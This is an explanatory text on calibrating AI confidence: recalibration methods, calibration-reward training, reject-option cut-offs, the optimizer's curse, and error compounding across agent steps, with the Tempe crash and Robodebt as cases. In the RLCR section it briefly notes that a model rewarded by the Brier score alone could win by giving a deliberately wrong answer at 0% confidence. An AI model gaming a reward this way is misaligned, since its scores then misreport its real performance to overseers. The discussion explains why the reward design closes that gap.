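Models that state their confidence also use very little of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of many mathematics problems from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with confidence below 50%. Most answers, right or wrong, had one of a few high values, so the clustering harms discrimination as well as calibration. Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggested that models may be imitating how people express confidence.

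### Rescaling the numbers

Recalibration does not change the model, but it needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on, such as a thousand past refunds that staff have checked.

The simplest widely used method is temperature scaling. A network computes a score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, T:

probability of option k = exp(z_k / T) ÷ sum over all options j of exp(z_j / T)

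With T at 1 the probabilities stay the same, and a higher T pulls them closer together. The engineer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. Suppose the refund agent gives one order a score of 3 and the other a score of 0, so it is 95% confident in the first. A temperature of 2.16 lowers this to 80%. The same temperature lowers 99% to 89% and leaves 50% unchanged. Accuracy stays the same because changing the temperature never changes which order the agent prefers.

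On the 110-layer image network, adjusting this one number cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. It also lowered the loss on new images, which had risen during training.

With only two outcomes, temperature scaling can move a probability towards 50% but never past it. That would not have been enough for the mathematical conjectures, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave every problem at least 50% and solved about 10%. Platt scaling adds an offset, b:

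recalibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Here z is the log-odds of the original probability, or the network's raw score. When a is 1, an offset of −2.64 turns the average forecast of 61.7% into 10.3%.

Both methods assume a particular shape of curve, but isotonic regression assumes only that higher confidence should never mean a lower success rate. It fits the best-fitting series of steps that never goes down. The five groups of conjectures, from lowest to highest confidence, had success rates of 2/42, 1/19, 3/17, 3/8 and 0/1. The last group's rate is lower than the fourth's, so the method merges the two, giving 3/9. The recalibrated probabilities are then about 5%, 5%, 18% and 33%.

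More flexible methods need more labelled cases. On the 110-layer network, isotonic regression left an ECE of 5.0%, while a method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the network's ECE to 25.5%. Even temperature scaling can fail on a small sample. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets every labelled case right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes every confidence 100%. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that recalibration cannot make the model more confident.

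When labels are unavailable, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's better calibration instead. With a small Gemma base model as the guide, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Recalibration doesn't help much in telling good answers from bad ones, because a map that keeps the confidence scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. If the shop holds back the hundred refunds with the lowest confidence, it will hold back the same hundred after recalibration.

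Some recalibration methods can slightly change how cases rank by confidence, for better or worse. Isotonic regression creates ties when it merges groups. Temperature scaling keeps the ranking of options within a case, but with three or more options it can change the ranking of the cases. Suppose the agent splits its probability 63%, 18.5% and 18.5% among three orders in one case, and 51%, 49% and almost nothing in another. At a temperature of 2, its top probabilities become 48% in the first case and about 50% in the second, so the second now ranks higher.

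Recalibration also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, as Guo and colleagues state. For example, a curve fitted on kitchenware may be inaccurate for concert tickets.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can change which answers get high confidence, which rescaling cannot. Damani and colleagues had a model reason about a question, give an answer and then state a probability q that the answer was right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

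reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so whichever answer the model gives, it scores best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence scores −0.60 on average and stating 20% scores 0.04. The model can still gain slightly by guessing, but no longer by overstating its confidence.

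Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss would also fail, because its penalties have no upper limit. A model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0%.

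On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%), and its AUROC was higher (0.69 against 0.50). Little of the improvement came from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, its ECE fell only to 0.34. A separate classifier trained to predict which answers were right did almost as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07, but it needs a second large model.

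### Successors to RLCR

RLCR has the model state its confidence once, after the answer. CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs, also has the model state its confidence before it starts to reason, and trains the two numbers towards different targets. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and solves it three times. Before reasoning, the target is 3/8 on every attempt, because the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem. After the answer, the target is 1 for the three right answers and 0 for the five wrong ones. The reward combines points for correctness and format with a squared-error term for each confidence number.

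The early estimate was hard to train. Its target is the same for all attempts at a problem, so its reward varied little between attempts and the other rewards outweighed it. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained it alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps on the smaller of their two models.

Wang and colleagues address the tendency of stated confidence to cluster around a few values, which they found persists under calibration rewards. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model outputs during training. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other. By their formula, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than if the model used both numbers equally often. RLCR lowered ECE in their training runs, but AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly moved between a few values it used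 often.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning. They draw 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result. On a question the model solves 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The training set includes every target value equally often. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers without copying the reasoning in them.

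The table compares these methods on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. Each figure for unfamiliar tasks is an average over three to eight datasets.

| Study and model size | Training | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, 7 billion | Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
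| Finlay and colleagues, 7 billion | Right-or-wrong reward | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | RLCR | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| | CALIBER | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30 billion | Right-or-wrong reward | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| | CALIBER | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | Right-or-wrong reward | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
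| | RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The studies use different tasks, so results can be compared only within a study. In every study, a calibration reward cuts ECE on unfamiliar tasks by roughly half or more. The 2026 methods reduce it further, but it remains well above its level on familiar tasks. These methods improve AUROC less on unfamiliar tasks, and for the smaller CALIBER model they do not improve it over RLCR.

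CALIBER and its rivals look somewhat better on familiar tasks than they should, because Finlay and colleagues chose the best version of each method using the same questions on which they report results. They didn't use the unfamiliar tasks to make that choice, and those tasks also provide the best evidence for giving each estimate its own target. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE on familiar tasks hardly changed for the smaller model, but it rose on every unfamiliar dataset for both models.

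Accuracy mostly held up, with exceptions. The 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 60% of a set of graduate-level science questions after right-or-wrong training, 58% after CALIBER and only 43% after RLCR. On SimpleQA, the smaller CALIBER model was right 5% of the time, but its average confidence was still about 35%. All these experiments used models of at most 30 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers.

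## How a wrong probability becomes a wrong action

An overstated probability does harm only when a system acts on it. The refund agent must send a payment or hold it for a member of staff to review. How confident it should be before paying depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

Suppose a right payment is worth 1 point to the shop, a wrong one loses 9, and holding the refund back is worth 0. If the payment has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

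p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so the agent should pay above 90% confidence and hold back below it. With a gain G from a right action and a loss L from a wrong one, the general rule is

cut-off = L ÷ (G + L)

If a wrong payment lost 99 points instead of 9, the cut-off would be 99%. The exam rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed uses the same formula.

The rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which covers pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states it in terms of losses. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, but rejects the case if that loss is higher than the loss from rejecting. Compared with a correct payment, holding a refund back loses 1 point and a wrong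 payment loses 10. The expected loss from paying is therefore 10(1 − p), which is below 1 when p is above 0.9, as before.

If a shop can't put a price on a wrong payment, its manager could set a maximum error rate among payments and have the agent pay as many refunds as that allows. Or she could fix the share of refunds that the agent must handle alone and ask for as few errors as possible among them. Franc and colleagues proved that these two problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, a cut-off on the expected loss of each case. Both can work with any score that ranks the cases correctly by risk, given enough labelled cases to place the cut-off, whereas a cut-off calculated from costs works only if, for example, predictions given a 90% probability are right 90% of the time.

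### Errors that cross the cut-off

Suppose the agent states 95% confidence in each of a group of refunds, but only 80% of them are right. It would calculate an average gain of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points per payment, when the actual result is an average loss of 1 point (0.80 − 1.80 = −1.0). Over a thousand such refunds, the shop would expect to gain 500 points but would lose 1,000.

The same 15 points of overconfidence can also be harmless. If the agent states 75% where the truth is 60%, it holds the refund back, which is the right decision at either figure. If it states 99% where the truth is 92%, it pays, and paying is still right, although each payment gains 0.2 points instead of the 0.9 that the agent's figure implies. Miscalibration leads to a wrong action only when the stated and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The average loss per case is then

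loss = (G + L) × distance between the true probability and the cut-off

For the refunds stated at 95%, this is 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. Under Chow's rule with a cut-off of 80%, a method only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%, and it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this feature of the rule to avoid estimating probabilities at all.

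Average calibration can be a poor guide to losses. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and a 60% chance on the other half, when it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2, which is large. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would make the same choices with perfectly calibrated forecasts, so the error does no harm. By contrast, a refund agent that assigns 92% confidence to every refund and is right on 88% has an ECE of only 0.04, but it pays every refund and loses an average of 0.2 points on each.

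Hu and Wu propose a measure called calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the most that recalibrating the predictions could gain for anyone who acts on them, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

A low ECE therefore limits the loss, but only loosely. The shop's payoffs range over 10 points, so with an ECE of 0.04 it can lose at most 0.8 points per refund, which is four times the actual loss in the example.

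A shop that knows its cut-off can check more directly. It can take past refunds with confidence just above 90% and see whether more than 90% of them were right, then see whether fewer than 90% of those just below were right.

A shop that suspects miscalibration but has too few cases to correct it can move the cut-off. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) considers a medical treatment whose benefit to a patient who needs it is 19 times the harm to one who doesn't, so doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 5%. If the risk estimates may be wrong, a lower cut-off might be safer, because missing a patient who needs treatment is the more harmful mistake. For refunds, paying wrongly is the more expensive mistake, so a cautious shop would raise the cut-off. If overconfidence could reach five percentage points, a cut-off of 95% would prevent payments that lose money on average,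 but it would also hold back many refunds that were worth paying.

One cut-off may not suit every kind of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class. The earlier agent stated 80% for both kettles and sofas but was right on 95% of the kettles. A cut-off of 90% would make it hold back both. Lowering the cut-off below 80% for kettles alone would let it pay for them and gain half a point on each.

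### Models that ignore the cut-off

A good probability helps only if the model uses it. Models have a default confidence cut-off for answering, even when nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open Google model, tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. By the cost formula, that cut-off makes sense only if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 times as much as a right one gains.

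Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt often has little effect on whether a model answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, the cut-off for answering is 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then applied the correct cut-off to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was so high that even the correct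 cut-off let through too many wrong answers.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models respond to the threshold itself or only to the option to abstain. Limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Under that limit, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the rate, but it fell by less than one percentage point. The models hardly used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models respond more. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they too scored worse than a model that never answers.

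A shop can avoid this failure by having code outside the model block the payment when the model's confidence is below 0.9. This check still depends on the accuracy of that confidence. When Moon recalibrated models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the recalibration to another, an external threshold of 75% did worse than giving the models the option to reply "I abstain".

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

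Choosing between actions is another source of overconfidence. Suppose the refund agent compares ten ways of settling a complaint, such as different vouchers and replacements, and picks the one it estimates is worth the most to the shop. All ten are actually worth 0, and each estimate contains a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54 because the agent picks the option with the highest error. This average rises with the number of options, from 0.85 for three to 2.5 for a hundred. If arranging a settlement costs 1 point, at least one of the ten worthless options will seem worth the cost about 82% of the time.

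*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in a 2007 correction to their simulations.

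Selection can inflate an estimate even when there is only one option, if that option has to pass a test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by one standard deviation of the test's random error. Suppose the change lowers the refund agent's accuracy by 1 point and the test error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement in about 16% of tests. In those tests, the measurement is about 1.5 points too high on average, so the harmful change appears to raise accuracy by about half a point.

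The remedy is to shrink every estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation between estimates is real:

shrunk estimate = average + h × (estimate − average)

h = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

When all ten settlements are worth the same, the true values have zero variance, so h is zero. Every estimate then shrinks to the average, and the winner's apparent value of 1.54 disappears. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, h is one half. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 2.18, but the settlement it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average, so halving the estimate gives the right figure.

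If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change which option wins, but it can show that the winner isn't worth its cost. If some are noisier than others, those shrink more, so an option the shop has rarely tried needs a higher raw estimate to win.

The curse arises because estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, for any given option, they average to its true value. They are calibrated if the options that receive a given estimate are worth that much on average. Shrinking turns unbiased estimates into calibrated ones, much as recalibration corrects a model's confidence.

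A model can be accurate and calibrated on past data and still lead to a bad choice if the option it rates highest is one it has little data on. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case, in which the chosen option brings no benefit at all. In the refund example, nearly all past vouchers might have been under £10. An agent that fitted a straight line to their results and picked the voucher with the best predicted outcome would choose the largest one available. Testing the model on past cases held back from the fitting doesn't solve the problem, because they contain just as few examples of the option it will choose.

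### Taking the maximum at every step

In a chain, a system may pick the highest estimate many times, and each inflated value can feed into another. This happens in Q-learning, a method by which a system learns from experience how valuable each action is in each situation. It updates its estimate for an action towards

immediate reward + highest estimated value among the next actions

Suppose a Q-learning system estimates the values of ten actions at each of four steps. Every action is worth 0, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. At the last step, the highest estimate averages 1.54. The third-step estimates include that value, so they centre on 1.54, and fresh errors raise the average of the highest to 3.08. At the first step, the highest estimate averages about 6.2, although every action is worth 0. A discount usually makes the value carried back from each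 step slightly smaller. Real Q-learning also averages over many updates, which makes the errors smaller, but they still accumulate upwards. *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the explanation to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993.

The errors don't have to be random to cause overestimation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) fitted a curve for each of ten equally good actions to the action's exact values at sample points. The curves were wrong between those points, in different places for different actions, so the highest of the ten estimates was often above the true value.

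Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and updates them on different experience. It picks an action with one set and estimates that action's value with the other. In the example with ten worthless options, it still picks the option with the highest estimate in the first set, but the second set's error for that option is unrelated, so the second estimate averages zero. When the options differ in value, the method can underestimate the value of the best one, because it sometimes picks an inferior option and estimates that option's value instead.

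Using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it reduces overestimation only to the extent that their errors are independent. Double DQN, a common version for neural networks, chooses an action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. The two copies share much of their training, so they also share many of their errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. An agent that uses the same model to choose a plan and then rate it is likely to have the same problem.

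### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system classified each object, predicted the object's path from that label, and decided whether to brake.

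| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
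| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it and that unknown objects would stay still. Whenever it relabeled an object, it also discarded the object's earlier positions, so the prediction step kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

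The system was overconfident in the sense that it based each prediction on the latest label as though that label were certain, even though the changing labels were a sign of doubt. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives no confidence scores, so the published record doesn't show whether the system's numerical confidence was miscalibrated. Better calibrated labels might not have been enough, because the design did not anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later ran the sensor data through updated software that kept an object's earlier positions. Uber reported that this version would have correctly identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The updated software included other changes too, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

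The braking rules were a separate problem because they reflected a judgement about which outcomes mattered. They gave great weight to avoiding unnecessary braking and none to reducing the speed of a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and Volvo's simulations suggest that this feature might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

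The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of operators, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The automated system's overconfidence in its labels helps explain why it failed to brake, but the death also depended on several safeguards being missing or failing.

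### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme's error came from dividing a person's annual income evenly over the year, a method called "income averaging". *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry by the financial regulator APRA, explains that the scheme relied heavily on this method.

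A hypothetical student earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then stops work and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. Averaging her annual income assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 and to owe money back. The debt is wrong even though the annual figure is right. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, notes that steady earnings are unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students.

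The scheme passed a guess about fortnightly income to the next step as though it were 100% certain. A realistic estimate of the probability that each debt was owed would have been low for anyone with irregular work. The scheme could have used that estimate to identify which cases needed payslips before it sent a demand.

This explains how the false debts arose, but not their scale or how long the scheme lasted. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases while the scheme was running. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found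 that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. Calibrated estimates could have identified the doubtful debts sooner, but the method would have been unlawful at any level of confidence, and officials already had years of warnings that it was unsound.

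## How probabilities combine across steps

The earlier estimate of 81% for the refund agent's four steps came from the product rule:

run confidence = confidence in step 1 × confidence in step 2 × … × confidence in step n

The result is correct under three conditions. The confidence assigned to each step must match its actual success rate. The run must succeed if every step succeeds and fail if any step fails. The steps must also be independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another. Real agents often break all three conditions, and the resulting errors can add up or partly cancel.

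### A small error over many steps

Take an agent that is 95% confident in every step but right only 90% of the time, with independent steps.

| Steps | Run confidence | Actual success | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.95 |
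| 50 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 14.9 |

The ratio of the agent's estimated chance of success to the true chance grows by 5.6% with every step and has no upper limit. The difference between them peaks at 13 steps and then shrinks, because both approach zero. A 50-step run is almost certain to fail, and even the overconfident agent estimates only an 8% chance of success.

How much harm overconfidence does depends on the decision. If a successful run gains as much as a failed run loses, the agent should start only runs with more than a 50% chance of success. The agent's estimate stays above 50% for runs of up to 13 steps, but the actual success rate drops below 50% at seven steps. The agent therefore wrongly starts runs of seven to 13 steps. For shorter and longer runs, it makes the same choice as a calibrated agent.

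An agent that estimates its error rate at 5% per step when the true rate is 10% will overestimate how long a chain it can handle. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps before a run is more likely to fail than succeed. If each step is 99% reliable, that point comes at 69 steps. This calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from a mistake, so the real number can be higher or lower.

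### Steps that succeed or fail together

Refund steps are unlikely to be independent. An email that includes the order number makes it easier to extract the request and also to find the order, so those two steps tend to succeed together. Correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 when the outcomes have no linear relationship and 1 when they always match. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

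chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps are each right 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one step being right and the other being right. That chance is 81% when the steps are independent, 82.8% when the correlation is 0.2, and 90% when they are perfectly correlated.

Even when an agent is calibrated at every step, multiplying its stated probabilities can give the wrong success rate for the whole run. Lin and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1 with a two-step run in which a hidden fair coin decides both steps. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In another, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in either version, so an agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, and the product rule gives 25%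 for the run. The actual success rate is 50% in the first version and zero in the second.

Even when nobody knows how the steps depend on one another, their success rates put limits on the run:

- highest possible success rate = the lowest success rate of any step
- lowest possible success rate = 1 − the sum of the steps' failure rates, or zero if that is negative

The first limit holds because a run can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. The second holds because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of each step's chance of failing.

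If four steps are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all four are right is between 80%, if their failures never overlap, and 95%, if they always do. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 81.5%, which is at most 1.5 points too high but could be more than 13 points too low. This is because rare failures seldom overlap by chance, so they can hardly overlap less than that, but they can overlap much more.

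The limits are far apart for longer or less reliable chains. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time could all succeed together in anywhere from 0% to 90% of runs, compared with 35% if the steps are independent. Zero is possible only if each run fails at exactly one step, with a different step failing in each tenth of the runs. That pattern is contrived, but milder negative dependence could occur in practice. For example, an agent with a fixed time limit might succeed at the first step by taking so long that it has to rush the second.

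A more ordinary cause of positive dependence is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the shop's emails are clear and half are vague. The agent gets each step right 99% of the time on clear emails and 81% of the time on vague ones, and its steps are independent within each kind. Multiplying its average step accuracy of 90% over four steps gives a predicted success rate of 65.6%. But the agent completes 96.1% of the clear cases and 43.0% of the vague ones, an average of 69.6%. Over ten steps, the predicted rate is 35% and the actual rate is 51%.

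If an agent could tell the two kinds of email apart and stated 99% or 81% accordingly, it could safely use the product rule on each case. The dependence comes only from averaging over cases of different difficulty.

The same thing happens when an agent repeats a task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks. If its attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, it would have solved about 2% of tasks eight times out of eight. It actually did so for 25%, presumably because some tasks were easy enough for it to solve nearly every time.

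### Hazards and the exact rule

Multiplication gives the exact answer, whatever the dependence, if each step's figure describes only runs in which every earlier step succeeded. The chance that a step fails in those runs is its hazard:

chance that every step succeeds = (1 − hazard of step 1) × (1 − hazard of step 2) × … × (1 − hazard of step n)

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that two steps are both correct is the chance that the first is correct times the chance that the second is correct when the first is. The result can differ from the product of the steps' average accuracies. Out of 1,000 refunds, an agent finds the right order in 900 and applies the refund policy correctly in 828 of those, or 92%. In the other 100, it has the wrong order and applies the policy correctly to that order in only 72. Its average accuracy is therefore 90% on each step, and multiplying the averages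 gives 81%, but it gets both steps right in 82.8% of refunds.

The policy step was right in 900 of the 1,000 runs, made up of 828 where the earlier step was also right and 72 where it was wrong. Both steps therefore had an average accuracy of 90%, and the product of the averages is 81%, but both steps were right in 82.8% of runs. The policy step's average is misleading because it includes the 100 runs that had already gone wrong. The hazard of a step is its error rate among runs that were correct up to that point. The hazards here were 10% and 8%, which give the correct result of 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828.

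Khanal and colleagues instead expect correlated errors to make success fall faster with length, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". Correlation alone can't cause this if a run succeeds only when every step is right. If finding the wrong order confused the agent so badly that it never applied the policy correctly afterwards, the 72 would become zero, the policy step's average accuracy would drop to 82.8%, and the product of the averages would drop to 74.5%. The success rate would still be 82.8%, because the affected runs had already failed.

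Lasting confusion lowers the success rate if the agent could otherwise have repaired its mistake. Success also falls faster when the risk of failure at each step rises during a run for another reason, such as an overlong context. So Khanal and colleagues may be right in what they expect of real agents, but correlation doesn't explain it.

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the chain rule to questions that require a language model to find several facts in sequence, such as the birth date of the lead actor in a film by the author of *Dune*. A step succeeds only if its answer is correct and also follows from the previous answer, which excludes lucky guesses after a mistake. If each step has at most a probability ε of failing when all earlier steps have succeeded, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability at least (1 −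 ε)ⁿ. The paper approximates this bound as 1 − nε, which is close for four steps with ε = 2% (92%, against an exact 92.2%) but not for ten steps with ε = 10% (zero, against about 35%).

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study chains that check each result before passing it on. Their guarantee needs only a limit on how often an accepted result is wrong that holds after every correct sequence of earlier results, so errors at different steps don't have to be independent. To guarantee 90% success over 100 steps in the worst case, that error rate must be below about 0.105%. A system that can repair mistakes may succeed with a higher error rate.

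### Testing steps separately

One way to estimate hazards is to give the model the correct input for a step and measure how often it gets that step wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs. The correct solution is known, so the researchers could test a random sample of moves as though every earlier move had been right. The error rate hardly changed as they added discs, which supports using one hazard for the whole chain. The estimate must be precise for a chain of a million moves, because an even chance of getting them all right requires a hazard below seven in ten million.

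Multiplying the accuracies of individual steps can give figures that are too optimistic, because models often do worse on a step inside a larger problem than on the same step alone. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joined school-level maths questions in pairs, using the answer to the first as a number in the second. A model that gets 90% of the first questions and 90% of the second questions right on their own should get about 81% of the pairs right. Cheaper models scored well below the figures predicted this way, although they did about as well as other models on the original questions.

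*AgentCoMa* (2025) found a similar shortfall with problems that combine one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. Models solved only 51% of the combined problems, and the average gap between solving the steps and solving the combination was 29%. In most failures, the same model could solve both steps separately. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for other models.

More recent models still have this problem, but grading errors exaggerate it. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 33% to 48% of its families of maths problems, depending on the model, as "composition gap" cases. After a review by GPT-5.5 removed cases with faulty grading or formatting, 24% to 37% of the families remained in that category.

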